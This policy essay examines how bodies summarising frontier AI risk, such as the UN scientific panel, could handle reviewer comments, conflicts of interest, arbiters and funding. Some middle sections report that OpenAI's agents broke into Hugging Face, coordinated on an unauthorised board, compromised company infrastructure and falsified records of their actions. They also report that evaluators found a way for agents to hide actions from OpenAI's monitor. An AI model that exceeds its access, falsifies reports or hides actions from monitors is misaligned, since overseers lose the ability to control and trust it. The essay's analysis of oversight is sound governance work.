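Suppose the panel repeats the passage in a draft of its 2027 report and sends the draft to an employee of an AI developer. The employee asks the panel to delete the doubling rate and write only that AI agents have "improved on some software tests". The employee's stated reason is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. The employer also expects the stronger wording to encourage regulation.

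It isn't always obvious whether a company would benefit from a stronger or a weaker claim. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the best time-horizon scores, so a developer looking for investors might want the sentence strengthened.

The employee's argument also has some merit. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI agents do worse on messier ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is far less impressive than finishing a week's work, even allowing for differences between the tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses company data like this to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do in practice.

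But OpenAI's data do not support deleting the doubling rate. In March its agents succeeded at 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. By October they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long, lasting four to eight hours. If the mix of tasks stayed roughly the same, the length they could manage at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months, which fits the panel's range. Naam points out that progress looks much slower if agents must succeed 80% of the time. The employee does have a good case for adding a caveat about messy work and reliability.

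An arbiter might struggle to tell the two reviewers apart from their comments alone, because both want the passage weakened, can quote METR's own warnings, and are partly right.

Several safeguards would help the company employee as much as the statistician. If the authors must answer every comment in writing, both reviewers get a reply, and a company with many staff could send far more comments than one academic. The National Academies' practice of removing names protects the statistician, but it also hides the employee's company ties from the authors. A monitor who can delay a report gives both reviewers some leverage, although the employee would still have to persuade the monitor that the authors' answer was inadequate.

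A dissent note helps whoever is entitled to one, whatever the merits of the objection. Neither the company's employee nor the statistician would normally be entitled to one at the International AI Safety Report. Government approval could help the company more than the statistician, because a government that wanted to protect its AI industry could object to the doubling rate until other delegates agreed to drop it, while the statistician would need every delegate to accept extra words.

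Declarations of interests would show the authors or the arbiter that one reviewer's employer could gain from the change. They wouldn't show whether the comment was correct, and an author who rejected it because of the declaration would lose a useful point about messy tasks. The statistician might also have something to declare. Even METR, which someone might reasonably ask to check the passage, gets free computing credits from the major AI companies, though it does not take their money.

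Publishing the comments with names and employers would do more. Readers could see that a developer had asked the authors to remove the number, what reason it gave and whether they agreed. A company might then hesitate to request a change it couldn't defend in public, while the statistician would lose nothing. The IPCC's records come closest to this.

The most useful test is whether the arbiter can check the evidence. Anyone could look up METR's notice about the 16-hour limit. An employee who relied on unpublished company results would be asking the arbiter to trust the company, and even outsiders who are given access by a developer can't always show the public what they found. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much the company's own AI had sped up its research. An arbiter who understood the measurements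 could grant the employee the caveat justified by the public data but refuse the deletion. None of the procedures in the table guarantees an arbiter with that expertise.

Recusing a reviewer would be the wrong remedy, because the authors would lose the comment and whatever the company knows about its systems. Recusal makes sense for someone who decides what to do with the comment. If the employee sat on the UN panel instead of reviewing its draft, they could propose the deletion and then help decide whether to accept it.

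## What independence would require of a body that summarises frontier AI risk

An arbiter can judge a reply to a reviewer's comment only by checking the evidence for that reply. This is often difficult in frontier AI. The companies that build the systems hold much of the evidence, and many of the people qualified to check it have worked for those companies or need their cooperation. Findings can go out of date within months, and some details are too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish.

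### What outsiders could check at OpenAI

Developers often measure their own systems. OpenAI, for example, produces the figures for how often its agents complete research tasks. An assessment body can quote those figures but can't repeat the measurement.

Outsiders had unusual access to a developer's evidence after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In late August, OpenAI published its own 38-page technical report and METR published a separate 91-page account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board.

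The researchers worked out that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would mark their test, not to steal the answers. In the press, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gave a less exact count, reporting that thousands of agents had used the board.

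According to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story republished by The Indian Express, OpenAI's report covered the whole two-month episode in less depth than the outside account. The outside account therefore added a great deal, but only about the dates OpenAI had chosen. Its scope excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's planned fixes. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said in the story that the infrastructure compromise was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

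OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The researchers' private report had over 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version. In return, METR could open its report by stating whether OpenAI had removed anything else that mattered to the conclusions. METR stated that it had not, except where noted. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and couldn't confirm its claims.

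The researchers also had limited time. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice to resolve questions they had raised. The Indian Express quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that their view of the incident changed a lot over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. An account written after the first visit would probably have been wrong about important things.

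The researchers couldn't read so many long transcripts themselves, so they used AI models to review them. METR's chief scientist found that these models accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had also falsified parts of the record of what they did. The falsification was small in scale, but it means that reviewers of AI risk, unlike reviewers in climate science, have to consider whether the systems under study have altered the evidence.

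A commenter on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have secrets to protect. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent. The public did learn much more than it would have from OpenAI alone, but a company that chooses the dates an investigation covers can exclude the week when its agents behaved worst.

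Another exercise at OpenAI that summer had stricter terms for publication. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so an assessment could cite the review as evidence of the flaws but not of the repair.

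### Experts with ties to the companies

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. In a footnote to its report, METR acknowledged that it also depends on good relations with developers. Its researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The same pressure presumably affects other evaluators whose access depends on a company's goodwill, but few organisations are so candid about it. A declaration of interests that covered only money would not reveal that pressure.

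The research community has similar ties to the AI industry. Bommasani (2025) acknowledges in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, depends heavily on industry funding and has leaders with industry ties.

Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would still be a mistake, because former employees can be a company's best-informed critics. Khlaaf used to work at OpenAI, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, whom The Indian Express quotes as complaining that the company faced no oversight. But former employees who still hold shares or hope to be rehired have a conflict of interest.

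Qualified people are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts on estimating the risks of advanced AI. Participants thought that useful estimates required people who understood both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and that such people were rare. They also thought that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. That rule is sensible, but it leaves fewer qualified people to choose from.

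### Old findings and secret ones

The review of OpenAI's monitoring examined the system as it stood on 21 July and was published on 22 October. OpenAI was already expanding it during the review, so the published findings described a system that had since changed. Similarly, Bommasani wrote in his paper that no genuine mechanism existed for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy, but had to add a footnote because the UN had created its panel in the meantime.

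A report can pass a careful review and still be out of date, and so misleading, by the time people read it. Most participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted important new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, to trigger updates. A fixed schedule can leave a wrong estimate uncorrected for months, or waste reviewers' time when little has changed.

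Secrecy is harder to address because some of it is justified. Publishing a method for evading a monitoring system before the company has fixed the weakness would be reckless. Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the main findings and trusted technical bodies get the details. They also suggested legal protection for companies that report a risk in good faith before they have a remedy.

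Commercial secrecy deserves more suspicion, since a company can use it to hide embarrassing findings as well as to protect intellectual property. Companies do fear, as Reuters also reported, that evaluators working inside one developer could carry its secrets to a rival. But someone other than the company should decide whether each deletion is necessary.

### Making the UN panel more open

Tucker and colleagues end their criticism of the UN panel with five remedies. They want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus, along with meeting summaries and its responses to expert feedback. They also want it to present competing scientific views and to use standard terms for how confident its members are.

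They also propose that the UN publish members' declarations of interests and the size and conditions of each donation, and that a standing committee decide when a member must withdraw. Donors would pay into a common pool instead of earmarking their gifts. A firewall would separate the panel's scientific work from the UN digital technologies office, which has its own policy mandate.

Defining consensus would be useful and take little work. If the panel required 36 of its 40 members to support a finding, readers would know that at most four had rejected it. Publishing the responses to feedback would give outsiders a record like the IPCC's. Publishing a summary of every meeting seems less valuable, because members might then save their real arguments for private calls.

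Tucker and colleagues assign the remedies for conflicts of interest and funding to governments and the UN Secretariat. That is right for donations and the body's secretariat, but its members can publish their own declarations of interest without anyone's permission.

The panel does not appear to have replied publicly in detail. One objection is that experts speak more freely in private, which is why the InterAcademy Council kept its own review confidential. A larger weakness is that none of the five remedies creates an arbiter. The standing committee could stop a member with a conflict of interest from ruling on a comment, but the remaining members would still be judging criticism of their own text.

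### What role to give governments

Pouget and colleagues, a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thought no single report could be both quick enough for scientists and inclusive enough for governments. They proposed that the UN produce a broad report every few years with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC, and that another organisation publish an annual report on advanced AI, with independent academics controlling the text. Governments might endorse the annual report's questions but would have little say in its conclusions.

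This arrangement would produce a fast report that no government could block and a slower one that governments would find hard to disown. It would also need two secretariats and two sets of experts drawn from the same small field. An AI report on the IPCC's schedule would be largely out of date by the time it was published. Pouget and colleagues conceded that an IPCC for AI might be too ambitious.

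Governments instead created a UN panel of scientists that reports every year, which is close to the design that Pouget and colleagues advised against. They had warned that such a panel might water down the discussion of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. They may prove right about legitimacy, but so far the panel's critics have complained that it dwells too much on catastrophe, which is the opposite of watering down the risks. Velasco and colleagues thought an independent panel was the right choice because its members stay out of policymaking, though Velasco is hardly neutral, since she heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat.

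The two-track plan would not by itself make review independent, because the academics with full control of the annual report would also judge the comments on it, as the Chair and writers of the International AI Safety Report do now.

Robert Trager, a core contributor to the two-track plan, later helped write a scheme that gave governments a limited role in a single body. Under *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft an annual report and a council of 40 governments would approve it. Any government on the council could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would need a two-thirds vote to change the text, or to approve the report if it couldn't reach consensus.

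This process would improve on line-by-line consensus and fit into a year. If all 40 governments voted, a change would need 27 votes, so one delegation could no longer delete a sentence, as one did in Berlin. Blocking approval would take 14 votes, so a handful of governments could no longer stop the report, as a few did in Nairobi.

The scheme would also let 27 governments overrule the experts on a question of fact, whereas IPCC authors can refuse a change to the summary that contradicts their chapters. Governments could add footnotes, as could councils of industry and civil society if their members were unanimous, but apparently experts who had lost a vote could not. Letting the experts veto any amendment that contradicted the evidence would fix the most serious of these problems.

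Richer countries would probably object, as they did to similar ideas during the UN negotiations, and adding a council of governments now would mean reopening the panel's founding resolution.

### Whether scientific institutions could take over

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to lead the search for consensus. He distinguishes this from summarising evidence, which he thinks the International AI Safety Report already does best. He helped write the report's first edition. He proposes a standing working group that would meet through the year, a special track for papers that compare conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys of participants before and after. Suitable topics would include which safety tests to trust.

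The surveys are probably the most useful part for reviewers. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, though attending doesn't make someone an expert. If a third of the relevant specialists rejected a claim that an assessment called settled, a reviewer could cite the figure and the authors would have to justify their wording. However, the view held by most of the people surveyed could still be wrong.

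Bommasani expects many researchers to object that NeurIPS should stay out of policy, or that the field is too divided to agree. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them. He is less persuasive about industry's influence, which he thinks NeurIPS can manage much as it handles conflicts of interest among paper reviewers. A conference can replace a paper's reviewer more easily than a source of funding, and as an arbiter NeurIPS would also be judging reports about its sponsors.

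An outside review committee run by science academies would come closest to the US National Academies' system. No detailed plan for such a committee for the AI bodies appears to be public. The nearest precedent is the InterAcademy Council's suggestion that an international scientific body oversee the IPCC's reviews. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation of national and international scientific bodies, is the closest candidate to run the committee.

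Pouget and colleagues considered the council as a host for the annual report, alongside the OECD and the network of national AI safety institutes. It was the only candidate they rated strong on both independence and global inclusiveness. They were unsure of its competence. Much of its funding is tied to individual projects, and it might lack the standing to get information from companies. These weaknesses are serious in an organisation that has to write a report, but less so in one that only appoints arbiters and pays their expenses.

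Governments might still object, as they declined to give the IPCC an outside arbiter. Some national academies are close to their own governments, so the InterAcademy Council's choices would not always look neutral. Authors might reasonably object to losing control to people who know less about AI. The arrangement could add only a modest amount of time, as the council's own quick review suggests.

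### Who should appoint the arbiters, and what they could do

The Chair or co-chairs of an AI assessment could not appoint independent arbiters, because they help write it. The UN Secretary-General doesn't write the panel's reports, but he selected its members and strongly supported its first brief. The British government is in a similar position with the International AI Safety Report, which it commissioned and helps staff. It would be better for a scientific organisation with no part in either report to appoint the arbiters.

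The International Science Council, for instance, could keep a pool of perhaps 20 arbiters and randomly assign several to each report. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment as a way to reduce conflicts of interest among evaluators. Random assignment would also stop authors from requesting a friendly arbiter. One pool could serve both AI bodies, as long as no arbiter ruled on both reports in the same year.

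The pool of people who check replies to review comments would need some AI specialists, because a generalist might accept a fluent but wrong answer about a benchmark. It should also include statisticians and safety engineers from industries such as aviation. They can usually tell whether a reply addresses a comment, and AI companies have less influence over their careers.

The UN panel could probably adopt this arrangement without a new resolution, since it can already consult outside experts informally. A voluntary commitment would be easy to abandon, but if the panel wrote it into published rules of procedure, outsiders would notice if the panel stopped following it.

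The arbiters' powers matter as much as their appointment. An unlimited veto would be risky for the UN panel, which must present a report every year and might miss its deadline because of a dispute over one paragraph. The National Academies' dispute over vitamins shows that a reviewer and an author can both be reasonable and still leave the public without a report. Arbiters who could only advise would have too little power, as the IPCC's Review Editors do.

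A middle course would let arbiters return an inadequate reply to the authors and delay the report for a fixed period. If the authors still refused to change the passage, the report would be published alongside a short objection from the arbiters. The Health Effects Institute already publishes disagreement this way. A company or government might use the objection to dismiss the whole report, but authors who expected it to be published would have a strong reason to settle the matter first.

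### When an interest should bar someone

Morse and colleagues would exclude from their expert committee anyone who currently works for a government or a company, or earns significant consulting fees from one. Former employees could serve. Each of the working groups that supply the committee could include up to three people with industry ties.

Under the rule, a Google DeepMind executive could join a working group but not the committee. Someone has to decide whether the rule applies to professors at public universities, who are state employees in many countries. The rule also does not seem to cover Bengio's position at LawZero, a non-profit, or METR's need for access to developers.

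It would be better for conflict-of-interest rules to be stricter for people with more power over the text. Reviewers would only have to declare their interests, because the authors can reject a self-serving comment. Authors could write about their own field, but would leave decisions about their employer, its competitors or their own research to colleagues, though they could still supply facts. Arbiters would have no current job, fees or shares in the industry, and would wait perhaps two years after leaving a developer before serving.

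Conflict-of-interest rules should cover competitors, because an employee of a rival has as clear an interest in a brief about OpenAI as an OpenAI employee does, though in the opposite direction. The standing committee that Tucker and colleagues propose could settle doubtful cases, as long as the authors did not choose its members.

### What to publish, and how to label developer evidence

The simplest reform would be to publish every comment with the authors' reply and the reviewer's name and employer. Doing this within a month of the report would let journalists and officials see the objections while they were still discussing the findings. Some reviewers would become more guarded, and a few company employees might refuse to take part.

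Dangerous details would have to be removed before publication. The arbiters could decide what to delete after hearing from the company, and publish a list giving the number of deletions and the general reason for each. METR's redaction statement on the Hugging Face incident is a workable model. The agreement for the monitoring review would be unsuitable because it barred evaluators from disclosing what OpenAI had removed.

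Readers also need to know where a finding came from, so an assessment could attach a short label giving the source of each important claim about a developer's systems.

| Label | Example from 2026 | What the label tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own claim | OpenAI's statement that it had patched flaws in its monitoring | Nobody outside the company has confirmed it |
| Outside analysis on the company's terms | METR's account of the Hugging Face incident | Outsiders examined the evidence, within limits the company set |
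| Outside measurement with public data | METR's time horizons | Other researchers can repeat the analysis |

Labels would partly address Tucker and colleagues' complaint that the UN panel criticises developers' self-assessment and then relies on it, but they would not make weak evidence stronger. A body could also require any headline finding that rests only on a company's own claim to say so in the same sentence. It could record when a company refuses to provide data, which might persuade some companies to cooperate.

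Checking company data requires someone with access. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect confidential data from several developers and pass on a combined or anonymous version. Jackson and colleagues describe a precedent in aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system because companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to regulators. But an intermediary decides what to filter out, so the arbiters would need the right to question it.

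### Who pays

Velasco and colleagues show that every way of funding a scientific body has a drawback. Money from the regular UN budget is stable but keeps the committee on atomic radiation small. Voluntary contributions let the IPCC do more but leave it dependent on donors. The UN's biodiversity platform has a flexible trust fund but must raise money constantly.

Funding from the regular budget would give the UN panel the most protection, but governments told the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources. The pooled fund that Tucker and colleagues want is more realistic. Money for the arbiters should come from a separate fund and cover several years, so that neither the authors nor the secretariat could cut it after an unwelcome ruling.

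Refusing all help from developers would be expensive. METR used $400,000 of credits on six days of access to one company. A body that did such checks itself would have to find similar sums, or accept free computing and disclose it. The number of other donors is also limited. The Omidyar Network, whose fund supports the UN panel, has also given grants to Tech Policy Press, the website that published Tucker and colleagues' criticism. The website disclosed this, which is about as much as can reasonably be expected.

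### An annual report and an urgent brief

The schedules below are illustrations and don't describe any body's plans. The annual report would go through twelve weeks of review.

| Time before publication | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 to 8 weeks | Authors stop adding evidence. Outside reviewers, including developers, comment on the draft |
| 8 to 4 weeks | Authors revise the text and answer every comment in writing |
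| 4 to 2 weeks | Arbiters compare the replies with the new text and return weak ones |
| 2 weeks to 1 week | Authors make final changes. Members who still disagree write dissent notes |
| Last week | Arbiters sign off the report or write an objection to print in it |
| 4 weeks after publication | The body releases the comments, replies and list of deletions |

If 40 reviewers sent 25 comments each, each of five arbiters would have 200 to check. Over ten working days, that is 20 a day, which is demanding but possible, especially if they concentrated on comments that could change a finding.

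This schedule would have left the UN panel only 36 of its 120 days to write its first report. With a full year, the authors would have 40 weeks.

The evidence would still become dated during the review. At the recent doubling time given in the UN panel's report, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete would grow by about half in twelve weeks. The authors could cover important late results in an addendum with its own date, reviewed like an urgent brief. Bengio's note on OpenAI's o3 model would have been a good candidate for one.

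An urgent brief could take two weeks.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The body announces the subject. Members with an interest withdraw, and two arbiters with no ties to the company start work |
| 1 to 6 | Authors write the brief and label the evidence |
| 7 to 9 | Six outside reviewers comment. The company corrects facts and asks for deletions |
| 10 and 11 | Authors reply in writing |
| 12 and 13 | Arbiters check the replies and rule on the deletions |
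| 14 | The body publishes the brief, with any objection from the arbiters |
| 44 | It releases the comments and replies |
| 104 | It confirms, corrects or withdraws the brief after a fuller review |

The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident 26 days after METR's report came out. That left time for a two-week review process, so urgency alone doesn't explain why the panel's announcement mentioned no outside review.

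A body can summarise an investigation in two weeks, but it can't conduct one in that time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that a full inquiry into why agents misbehaved, including whether particular training runs had encouraged it, could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A brief on this schedule should therefore report what the agents did and mark the causes as unknown. If investigators later traced the behaviour to a training run, the fuller review could include that finding.
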